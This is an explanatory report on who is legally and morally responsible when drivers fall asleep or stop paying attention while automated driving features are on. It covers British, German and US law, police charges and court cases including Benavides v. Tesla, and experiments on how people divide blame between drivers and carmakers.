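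In September 2026 SAE International published a new edition of its standard, with different short descriptions of the levels. Level 2, previously "partial driving automation", is now driver support "with continual driver supervision necessary". This is an improvement because the old description covered only the machine and left out what the driver has to do, although few drivers will read an engineering standard.

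SAE International also warns that its roles are technical and that "driver" may have a different meaning in law.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this is a person in an authorised automated vehicle with the relevant feature switched on, who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it. Someone supervising a Level 2 car doesn't qualify and remains an ordinary driver.

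The law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver for most purposes, but gives them immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for the driving, according to the law firm SHMA's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

The immunity doesn't cover the driver's "condition or qualifications", so it wouldn't protect someone who was drunk or had no licence. Another law firm's guide, Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?*, adds that the user-in-charge must make sure passengers wear seatbelts and must not use a mobile phone, because they have to be ready to take control. The phone ban is stricter than SAE's description of Level 3, in which the person may be reading e-mail.

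The immunity can end while the car is still driving. A takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", starts a transition period. The user-in-charge is still immune during that period, but afterwards can be guilty of driving offences even if they have not touched the wheel. They remain immune if the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.

The Act also protects people who take over a car that is already in a dangerous situation. Suppose the car returns control just before it reaches a stopped van, and the person brakes at once but still hits the van. The person isn't guilty of an offence that results from what the car did before they took over, unless their own driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This fits the evidence on takeovers, since a driver can respond quickly and still have too little room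 to stop.

Anyone relying on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. Someone who was asleep can't testify about whether the car issued a takeover request, so they would probably depend on the car's data.

This part of the Act has no express rule on sleep. A person asleep in the driver's seat is probably still "in position to exercise control", because the Act elsewhere uses similar words for someone who moves away from the controls. If so, the sleeper would keep the immunity until a transition period ended. But a court could decide that a sleeping person is in no position to control anything. Ministers could settle this, because the Act lets them change or clarify how existing traffic law applies to a user-in-charge.

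The law is clearer about someone who climbs into the back to sleep. That person still counts as the driver if nobody takes their place. It is an offence to use a moving vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless the vehicle has a feature authorised for such journeys and a licensed operator oversees the trip. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. A person asleep in the front could be just as slow to respond but might not be committing an offence.

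The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024.

### Germany and the United States

Germany kept the word "driver" but changed what the driver has to do. Since 2017, its Road Traffic Act has treated a person who switches on a highly automated driving function as the driver, even though they aren't steering. They may turn their attention away from the road but may not sleep, because they must be ready to take over without delay if the car prompts them to or if it is obvious that the function can no longer be used as intended.

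A 2021 amendment to German law allows cars to operate without a driver in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who can be outside the car, must be able to switch the system off. The people inside are passengers and can sleep. German law also makes the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, liable to compensate victims in most crashes, whoever was driving.

In the United States, NHTSA has accepted that a machine can be the driver for some purposes. In 2016 it told Google that, for a proposed car without a steering wheel or pedals, it would interpret "driver" in federal vehicle standards to mean the self-driving system. Those standards set requirements for equipment, such as how much the driver must be able to see in the mirrors. NHTSA didn't decide who would pay a fine or compensate a victim, which is largely a matter for the states.

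### The same sleeper under different rules

Suppose a person is asleep in the driver's seat at 3 a.m. when their car hits a broken-down van. Their position depends on what was running:

| Feature and country | Person's role | May they sleep? | Who answers for the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, in all three countries | Driver | No | The driver, and possibly the maker if there was a defect |
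| Level 3, Germany | Driver who may look away | No | The keeper for compensation; the driver too if at fault |
| User-in-charge feature, Britain, no takeover request | User-in-charge | No express rule in Part 2 | The authorised self-driving entity |
| The same feature after the transition period | User-in-charge without immunity | No express rule in Part 2 | The person can be guilty of driving offences |
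| Britain, feature that needs no user-in-charge | Passenger | Yes | The authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the trip |

A sleeping user-in-charge has more legal protection when the car performs worse. The sleepers in the third and fourth rows behave identically, but if the car fails to detect the van, it issues no takeover request and the sleeper keeps the immunity. If the car detects the van and issues a request in good time, the sleeper can be guilty of an offence.

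The law allows a user-in-charge to stop watching the road, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing a hazard that the car also failed to detect. They are still responsible for responding to a request to take over, and falling asleep makes that much harder. But the threat of prosecution gives people little reason to stay awake if they don't expect a request.

SAE's roles don't match the British ones exactly. The person in SAE's motorway example is a passenger and has no duty to take over. If Britain authorised the same Level 4 feature as needing a user-in-charge, that person would have some of a driver's legal duties. A buyer who heard only that the car was "Level 4" could wrongly think they were free to sleep.

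### People blame passengers who have no control

The public may hold a person responsible for a crash even when that person had no control over the vehicle. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven online experiments on this question, six in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 participants. Each participant read about one of three people whose vehicle had injured a pedestrian: the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. The fully automated cars had no steering wheel or pedals.

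In the owner's version, the system malfunctioned while the owner was looking at a phone, and the car hit a pedestrian who had suddenly crossed a city street. In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and another party. The other party was the carmaker when the occupant owned the car, the maker and operator when the occupant was in a driverless taxi, and the taxi driver when the occupant was in an ordinary taxi. Participants divided the points separately for who caused the injury, who deserved blame and who was legally liable, and Zhai and colleagues averaged the three answers.

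People held the occupants of driverless vehicles more responsible than an ordinary taxi passenger. The table below shows the pooled results of five experiments. The last column expresses each difference as the chance that a random participant judging the first person would assign more responsibility than one judging the second, assuming the answers follow a normal curve. If there were no difference, the chance would be 50%.

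| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Car owner and ordinary taxi passenger | 1.07 (0.93 to 1.21) | 78% |
| Driverless taxi passenger and ordinary taxi passenger | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.82) | 68% |
| Car owner and driverless taxi passenger | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 61% |

The pattern also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the occupant, even though people usually judge themselves leniently. It appeared again when they rated the occupant's responsibility on a scale instead of dividing points. The scale result makes it less likely that the ordinary taxi passenger received little blame only because the taxi driver had taken most of the points. But the taxi driver was still an obvious person to blame, with no equivalent in the driverless cars.

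### Could the passengers have seen it coming?

Two of the experiments provided evidence against the simplest explanation, that participants mistakenly thought people in driverless cars had some control. Before reading about the crash, participants rated how much control the occupant had, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the three vehicles in either China or South Korea.

Zhai and colleagues think that people blame these occupants partly because they expect them to foresee what might go wrong. The 369 participants in an experiment agreed most strongly that the car's owner should have anticipated such an accident, and least strongly that the ordinary taxi passenger should have. Statistically, this expectation accounted for about 40% of the owner's extra responsibility and 45% of the driverless taxi passenger's.

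However, participants rated foreseeability after they had assigned responsibility. Some may have blamed the occupant first and then rated the accident as foreseeable to justify the blame. A stronger test would vary how foreseeable the accident was, for example by telling only some participants that the occupant had read about similar crashes.

Another result is hard to explain by foreseeability alone. In one experiment, the person had called the vehicle with a phone app and was still waiting for it when it hit the pedestrian. Participants assigned similar responsibility to a person waiting for a driverless taxi and one waiting for an ordinary taxi, although someone who orders a driverless taxi can foresee the risk as well as someone who rides in it. Being in the vehicle seems to matter in itself, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to the accident could be a factor. Participants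 still held the car's owner more responsible than either taxi customer, which suggests that ownership matters too.

Some laws also make these occupants liable. Zhai and colleagues describe rules in the Chinese city of Shenzhen under which a person in the driver's seat must compensate the victim even if the car was driving itself. If nobody is in that seat, the owner or user pays. Whoever pays can then claim the money back from the maker or seller if the car was defective. In Britain, a 2018 law instead makes the insurer pay if the car was used properly. The Shenzhen rule gives victims someone to claim from quickly, but leaves an individual to pursue a carmaker over a technical fault.

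The participants didn't need to agree with either law. Zhai and colleagues don't propose turning the participants' answers into rules, but they warn that blame could put people off using driverless cars.

### What a product name tells people they may do

Calling someone a "passenger" mostly affects how others judge them after a crash, while a product's name can change what they do beforehand. In a survey published in 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave about 2,000 American drivers the names of Level 2 systems without telling them what the systems did. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of four other names. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with about 3% for the others.

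Twice as many people said they would nap, but they were still a small minority. The survey can't show how owners behave, because owners see instructions and warnings that these participants didn't. Some participants had probably heard of Autopilot, so they may have been responding to Tesla's reputation as well as to the word. But the product has 1.74 million paying users, so it matters even if only a small share of them misunderstand its name.

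In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department found that Tesla had misled consumers by marketing its systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it later dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state. The case was about advertising, so the department didn't have to show that either name had caused a crash.

A better name might discourage owners who nap on purpose because they believe the car can drive itself. But the owner who told NBC News that he sleeps while FSD drives was relying on his experience with the system, so a new name would probably not change his mind.

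### Separating the word from the duty

The experiments by Zhai and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the word "passenger". The car's occupant was an "owner" and the other two were "passengers", so the difference between how participants judged the owner and the driverless taxi passenger combines the effect of the word with that of owning the car. Participants also judged the two taxi passengers differently, even though both had the same label and the same lack of control, so calling someone a passenger is not enough to protect them from blame.

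Calling the person a "driver" may still increase how much people blame them. In an earlier experiment, about a third of participants blamed the person in a fully automated car, whom the researchers had called the "driver". Zhai and colleagues suspect that the word contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, since participants in their own study also blamed people described as passengers.

To measure the effect of the word, researchers would give all participants the same story about a Level 2 crash and change only whether it said "driver", "passenger" or "person in the driver's seat". Every version would also have to state the same duty. Otherwise, participants who read "passenger" might assume that the person was allowed to look away, and the results would reflect that assumption instead of the word alone. A second comparison could change the duty but not the word, and a third could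 change how much time the person had to respond.

Such an experiment would need almost 400 people for each version of the story to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Zhai and colleagues had about 130 per version, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.35.

Renaming the person wouldn't change what the car can do. If a carmaker called the user of a Level 2 system a passenger, the system would still miss some stopped vans, and nobody would have a duty to look for them. "Driver" is the accurate word for someone with that duty, but it comes from cars in which the person responsible for steering also does the steering. A judge or newspaper reader who hears that "the driver failed to brake" may picture someone who was steering and paying attention to the road, when the person had spent an hour watching the car brake for them.

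## Whom have police and courts held responsible?

Courts have to decide how a driver can be guilty of a crash that happened while they were asleep and couldn't choose to brake. Australian judges have worked out an unusually detailed answer, which depends on what the driver did before falling asleep.

### Guilt for a crash during sleep

In Jiminez v The Queen (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a sleeping driver's actions are neither conscious nor voluntary, so they can't amount to dangerous driving. The relevant driving is "that which immediately precedes his falling asleep", in a passage quoted by NSW Courts, a legal website. The judges approved the reasoning in an earlier case, Kroon v The Queen, that everyone who falls asleep at the wheel has first been driving while awake, and that a driver who carries on despite a significant risk of falling asleep is at fault. It is enough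 that the driver ought to have known about the risk.

A jury in New South Wales may have to decide two questions, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Dangerous driving*, a guide for trial judges. The first is whether the driver was so tired that their driving was a real danger to others, whatever they thought at the time. If so, the second is whether they honestly and reasonably believed that it was safe to drive. The prosecution must disprove this belief beyond reasonable doubt. Relevant evidence includes how long the person had been driving, how much they had slept and whether they had felt drowsy.

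Australian Emergency Law (2020), a legal blog, describes a case in which this rule protected a driver. An ambulance driver in South Australia switched on cruise control at about 2.33 a.m. and fell asleep. The ambulance rolled over at about 2.50, killing the patient. Prosecutors argued he had been driving dangerously since about the time he switched on the cruise control. But he had slept for 13 of the 24 hours before his shift, had taken a 15-minute break less than an hour before the crash, and said he hadn't felt drowsy. He probably also had severe undiagnosed sleep apnoea. The judge acquitted him in 2020 because a reasonable person in his position wouldn't have expected to fall asleep.

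*Fatal distraction*, a 2003 study of fatal crashes and their legal outcomes, argued that the Jiminez ruling appeared to conflict with medical research and with legal opinion in other countries. It also called for more research into whether people with sleep disorders notice their own sleepiness. Until that is clearer, a jury will find it hard to judge a driver who says they fell asleep without warning.

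### If automation brings on the sleepiness

A supervising driver would probably count as driving under this rule. The guide for New South Wales judges says a person can be a driver without being able to steer, as long as they control how the vehicle moves and stops. A defence lawyer could dispute this, because the state's Crimes Act doesn't define "drive".

Fault is easiest to assign when drivers nap on purpose, because they choose to stop supervising. A driver who is already struggling to stay awake and switches on the automation to get home is also clearly at fault, much like a tired driver in an ordinary car.

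Fault is harder to judge when a rested driver becomes drowsy after half an hour of watching the car steer. They did nothing wrong by switching the system on. They would be at fault from the point when they noticed, or should have noticed, signs of sleepiness and didn't stop. But passive fatigue can feel fairly comfortable, so they may not have recognised the danger. A driver who had nodded off in the same car the week before would find it harder to claim they were unaware of the danger.

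The car's warnings could help the prosecution or the defense. If the car recorded a drowsiness alert ten minutes before the crash, prosecutors could argue that the driver knew the risk. But Tesla's prompt suggesting FSD to drowsy drivers implies that they can continue with the automation on, and a defendant could cite it as a reason for believing that this was safe. The ambulance case doesn't settle this, because cruise control leaves the steering to the driver.

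### How police charge sleeping drivers

Police often have to use an offence written for something else. On 2 September 2026, a California Highway Patrol officer saw a man slumped in a Tesla travelling at about 60 mph on Interstate 80 in Solano County. The driver received a citation for unsafe speed. In World Journal's *特斯拉時速60哩狂奔 駕駛竟睡著 警沿路跟拍開罰單*, an officer explained that California has no specific offence of sleeping while a driver-assistance system is on, and said the only safe speed for someone who is asleep is zero. FSD was reportedly on, according to Jang.

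This choice of charge also makes sleeping drivers harder to count. Anyone searching traffic records for drivers who fell asleep would miss the Solano driver, who is listed there for driving too fast.

In South Barrington, Illinois, at 10.35 p.m. on 15 October 2025, a Tesla Model Y hit a stopped police vehicle that had its emergency lights on and pushed it into a lorry. Borcia (2025) reports that the driver told officers the car was in self-driving mode and that he had fallen asleep and woken too late. Two officers and the lorry driver went to hospital with non-life-threatening injuries. The Daily Herald's *Asleep at the wheel* reports that police cited the Tesla driver for failing to reduce speed and for breaking a state law that requires drivers to slow down and change lanes near a stopped emergency vehicle; neither offence requires proof that he was asleep.

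The crash near Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 was more serious. Highway patrol officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with flares and cones after a fatal accident. A Tesla entered the closed lanes at freeway speed and hit a patrol car with two officers inside, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Both officers were seriously injured but left hospital the next day. KQED reports that the 22-year-old driver wasn't drunk. The authorities had not announced any charges when Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* described the investigation later that month.

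The driver told police that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. But police did not say whether the system had been on throughout, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026). If the car's data confirm his account, the car drove past cones, flares and flashing lights without stopping, and its driver monitoring failed to prevent the crash. If the data show that he had switched FSD off or was pressing the accelerator, the case against Tesla would be much weaker.

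Police in Ottawa stopped a Tesla on Highway 417 during rush hour on 10 November 2026 and charged the driver, who they said was asleep, with careless driving. They laid the charge even though an officer said the car had been moving through traffic without any driving errors, according to Richman in *Tesla Driver in Ottawa Charged After Police Say They Caught Them Asleep*. A conviction would bring a fine of C$490 and six demerit points.

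| Case | Driver's account | Vehicle data made public | Charge or citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Barrington, October 2025 | Asleep in self-driving mode | None reported | Failing to reduce speed; failing to slow down and change lanes |
| Solano County, September 2026 | Not reported | None reported | Unsafe speed |
| Fairfield, October 2026 | Asleep with FSD on | None reported | None announced later that month |
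| Ottawa, November 2026 | Not reported | None reported | Careless driving |

A driver may also deny having slept. In 2021 a deputy in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, followed a Tesla for about two miles before its driver noticed him. The driver said he hadn't been asleep and received a citation for inattentive driving, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Tesla driver from Palatine accused of sleeping while on autopilot* (2021). Police can bring a charge like this without proving whether a driver who failed to notice a siren was asleep or just not paying attention.

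The way a car is moving can provide some evidence that its driver is unresponsive. Greenwich Free Press' *Teen Asleep in Self-Driving Tesla on I-91 Charged by CT State Police* (2025) reports that police in Connecticut found a driver slumped over in a Tesla at half past midnight. The car was travelling at about 30 mph in the middle lane of a motorway with its hazard lights flashing. Its speed and lights suggest that it had detected an unresponsive driver and slowed down, but it was still a hazard to faster traffic.

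### Prosecutions after a death

Prosecutors have brought much more serious charges when someone has died. In December 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. A Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the steering wheel, but its data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

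In March 2018, a car testing Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a duty to watch the road and take over, similar to that of a driver using a Level 2 car sold to the public. The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly. One prosecutor's office found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

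In April 2024, a Tesla using FSD killed a motorcyclist near Seattle. Police arrested the 56-year-old driver on suspicion of vehicular homicide after he admitted looking at his phone, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Police* (2024).

After a crash in Katy, Texas, the driver gave an account that conflicts with what prosecutors say the car recorded. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver, a 44-year-old man making food deliveries, told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had switched on FSD, but adds that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

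Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* gives the prosecution's reconstruction of the crash. FSD had begun to signal and steer left towards the next delivery when the driver pressed the accelerator. The steering wheel straightened and the car continued towards the houses. He held the pedal fully down for about six seconds and didn't brake in the minute before the crash. Investigators found no mechanical fault, stuck pedal or obstructing floor mat. On his phone, they also found internet searches from the previous weeks, including "Tesla fsd too timid".

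Such data are good evidence that the pedal was pressed, but weaker evidence of the driver's state of mind. If he did lose consciousness without warning, he could argue that he didn't press it voluntarily. Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. These results make a medical emergency less likely but can't rule out sleep. The searches suggest a motive for driving faster than FSD would, but many owners who complain that their car is too cautious never crash.

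Prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter over a Texas crash that killed a woman, alleging that he had acted recklessly. He faces two to 20 years in prison if convicted. Fortune (2026) reports that the NTSB's finding suggests Full Self-Driving (FSD) wasn't to blame, but the NTSB is still investigating the cause. NHTSA is also investigating the crash (Chen, 2026, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*).

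### Benavides v. Tesla

In the best-known civil case against Tesla, the driver had also pressed the accelerator. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

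Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads, because it checked for hands on the wheel instead of attention, and because its emergency braking didn't respond to vehicles outside the lane. They also said Tesla hadn't warned drivers properly. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, they also accused Tesla of marketing Autopilot in a way that encouraged drivers to rely on it too much.

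In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He had been speeding in the dark and overriding the cruise control with the accelerator, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the collision. This is a strong reply to the complaint about emergency braking but a weaker one on driver monitoring, because a driver can keep one hand on the wheel while looking for a phone, as McGee did. Still, it's hard to know whether better monitoring would have got his eyes back on the road in time, since a car at 62 mph travels about 140 metres in five seconds.

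In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School (2025) reports. Tesla therefore owed 33% of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed $19.5 million to the Benavides side, which implies total losses there of about $59 million. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages totaled $42.6 million.

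The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $242.6 million. Punitive damages punish Tesla for its own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault doesn't reduce them. Tesla's total excludes his 67% share of the losses, about $86 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

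Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or at least cut the damages. It argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, and that the US Constitution caps them in this case at the amount of that share. It also argued that the victims' total losses should be valued at no more than $69 million. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

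| Possible outcome | Compensatory damages from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdict | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Three-times limit applied | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Losses cut to $69 million, with equal punitive damages | 22.8 | 22.8 | 45.6 |
| Tesla wins on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It would pay less than that only if it won one of its more ambitious arguments.

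In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding ample evidence for it and no new arguments from Tesla (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on 9 November 2026 was still asking it to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that its defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The court could therefore still change or throw out the division of fault.

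Even if the Benavides verdict stands, it is a poor guide to how most claims end. Many similar cases against Tesla never reached trial because judges dismissed them or Tesla settled (Fortune, 2025). In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, 2025). The Benavides case differed because the victims were bystanders, who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

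### Why a guilty driver doesn't clear the carmaker

In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed an offence. Jurors don't partially convict a defendant because someone else also made mistakes. In a civil case like Benavides, the plaintiffs usually have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, and jurors can divide responsibility by percentage between several causes.

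A crash can have more than one cause. If McGee had watched the road, he wouldn't have hit the SUV. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have been steering and watching the road. The jury could accept that McGee's inattention was a cause and still hold Tesla partly responsible. A driver's inattention is also only a limited defence for a carmaker if the missing safeguard was meant to deal with inattentive drivers.

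A trade association told the appeals court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Tesla argues that companies might withdraw useful safety features to avoid such claims. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

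Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends on when companies have to pay. Companies that had to pay whenever a driver misused the automation would have a reason to sell less of it, including systems that prevent crashes. If they had to pay only when a practical safeguard would probably have prevented the harm, they could reduce their costs by adding the safeguard.

By that standard, a crash like the one near Fairfield could produce a stronger claim against a carmaker than the one in the Benavides case. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was looking for his phone, so Tesla could argue that he had overridden the car. If a driver was asleep and touched nothing, Tesla would have to explain why the car neither detected that he was asleep nor stopped for the closed lanes. The driver could still be guilty of continuing to drive when he knew he was tired.

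## Whom do people blame, and is the blame fair?

Jurors sometimes have to divide blame for a crash between a driver and a carmaker. Psychologists study how ordinary people make this judgement by giving them short stories about crashes and asking them to rate how much blame everyone involved deserves. People usually blame the driver of a partially automated car more than the car or its maker. Surveys can't establish whether the driver deserves that blame.

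### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their colleagues. In most of their stories, a car killed a pedestrian while two "drivers" shared control. One drove while the other monitored the first and could override it, and either could be a human or a machine. A human monitoring a machine represented a system like Tesla's Autopilot.

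In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the monitor wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the monitor, whether it was a human or a machine. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor didn't step in, much as a supervising driver might miss a silent failure. Both had made a mistake in these stories, and participants blamed the human more.

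| Experiment | Participants | Type of story | Extra blame for the human, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

People blamed the human more than the machine in all five experiments, but the gap was much smaller in the representative sample, at 2.6 points. That difference is statistically significant, but it hardly shows that the public excuses the machine, whose blame rating was still about 66 out of 100 when it was the main driver.

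The evidence is stronger that having a human monitor reduces the blame on the machine. In the second experiment, the machine and its maker received an average blame rating of 75.6 when the car was driving alone and 59.5 when a human was monitoring it, even though the machine made the same mistake in both stories. The lower blame might be justified because a maker promises less when it sells a car as needing supervision than when it sells one as fully automated. But a driver's inattention doesn't make the car's own mistake less serious.

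Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, who would then have little reason to improve their cars. They suggest that national safety rules may be needed. But juries don't always excuse the carmaker, since the Benavides jury put a third of the fault on Tesla.

### Blaming a driver who was unable to respond

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people consider the driver's ability to respond when assigning blame. They recruited 250 people and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose car had driven without trouble for a long time. The car then reached a situation it couldn't handle and signalled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

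In one story, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the others, Robyn had been distracted, either deliberately (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or unintentionally (thinking about dinner or a holiday).

Participants rated a distracted Robyn as less able to take over than an attentive Robyn, by about 35 points on a 100-point scale, as estimated from the researchers' statistical model. But they held the distracted driver more responsible. It made no significant difference whether the distraction was deliberate.

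Participants rated blame separately for the driver (Robyn), the car and the manufacturer. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points lower than Robyn and the car about 65 points lower. Because the ratings were separate, the manufacturer's low score can't be the result of having to divide a fixed amount of blame.

When asked for their reasons, many participants said that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known it could fail and was supposed to supervise it. Only a few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and they blamed Robyn less. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 rarely or never drove with partial automation. Beckers and colleagues didn't tell them about the research on vigilance, so many may not have known how hard supervising is. It is still unknown whether that knowledge would change their ratings.

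### Sleep compared with phones, work and drink

In *Attention all "drivers"*, Wotton, Bennett and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 205 people to read about a manual, partially automated, highly automated or fully automated vehicle that hit a pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat was using a phone, asleep, working or under the influence.

What the driver was doing had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the driver or on what they thought should happen next. As automation increased, participants blamed the driver less and the manufacturer and the government more, but they still gave the driver some of the blame in the fully automated vehicle.

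Surprisingly, a sleeping driver received about as much blame as an intoxicated one. Participants may have thought any failure to watch the road was equally bad. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference, since it had only about 50 people for each level of automation. Because it compared sleep with other behaviour, it can't show whether people judge a planned nap more harshly than an accidental doze.

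People who might have to supervise can be just as strict. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a self-driving ambulance. Although the crew wouldn't need to touch the wheel or pedals, 21 of the 34 held the crew mainly responsible for a crash on a non-emergency journey, and 19 for a crash on an emergency one. One respondent wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be liable for a crash. The survey is too small to represent the profession, but it suggests that a strong sense of professional duty can lead people to accept blame for something they don't control.

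### Why some experiments find more blame for the machine

Peng Liu and his colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Participants assigned more blame for a crash caused by a car's automation than for one caused by its human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021). They also considered the automation's crash more serious and thought the victim should receive more compensation. The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, such as anger.

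Liu's and Awad's results are compatible because Liu's participants judged crashes with different causes, while Awad's judged a human and a machine that had both made mistakes in the same crash. People may be angrier at a machine that fails on its own than at a human who does the same, but they may blame the machine less when a human was supposed to catch its mistake.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people judge machines more harshly. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people read about identical mistakes by either a human or a machine driving alone, and blamed the machine more. But *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such difference in three experiments with 628 people. Participants blamed whoever had broken a rule, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. The human and the machine in these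 stories acted independently, so neither had a duty to supervise the other.

That duty may explain much of the blame in the stories by Awad and Beckers, where the human's job was to catch the machine's errors. Blame also depends on how much control people think the human has. Zhai, Wang and Liu surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea for *Human and machine drivers* (2023), using stories based on the fatal Uber crash. Participants held the human less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the human had less control. When the driver and a Level 3 car were both at fault, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

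A driver can get most of the blame for a crash but still less than they would in an ordinary car. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), participants held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI driving assistant was on than when it was off, by about half a standard deviation.

### What hypothetical cases can't show

Participants in these experiments know that nobody was hurt, and they usually learn the important facts in a few sentences. Jurors hear lawyers argue over what the car recorded and whether the driver was asleep. Awad and colleagues think people may judge others in invented stories roughly as they would in real life, but they accept that emotional news reports and opinion pieces will also influence the public.

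People judging a story also haven't done the task themselves. Douer and Meyer (2020) point out in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* that people who work with an automated system may see their own responsibility differently from how observers see it. Someone who has never supervised a car for an hour may think it takes only a little willpower.

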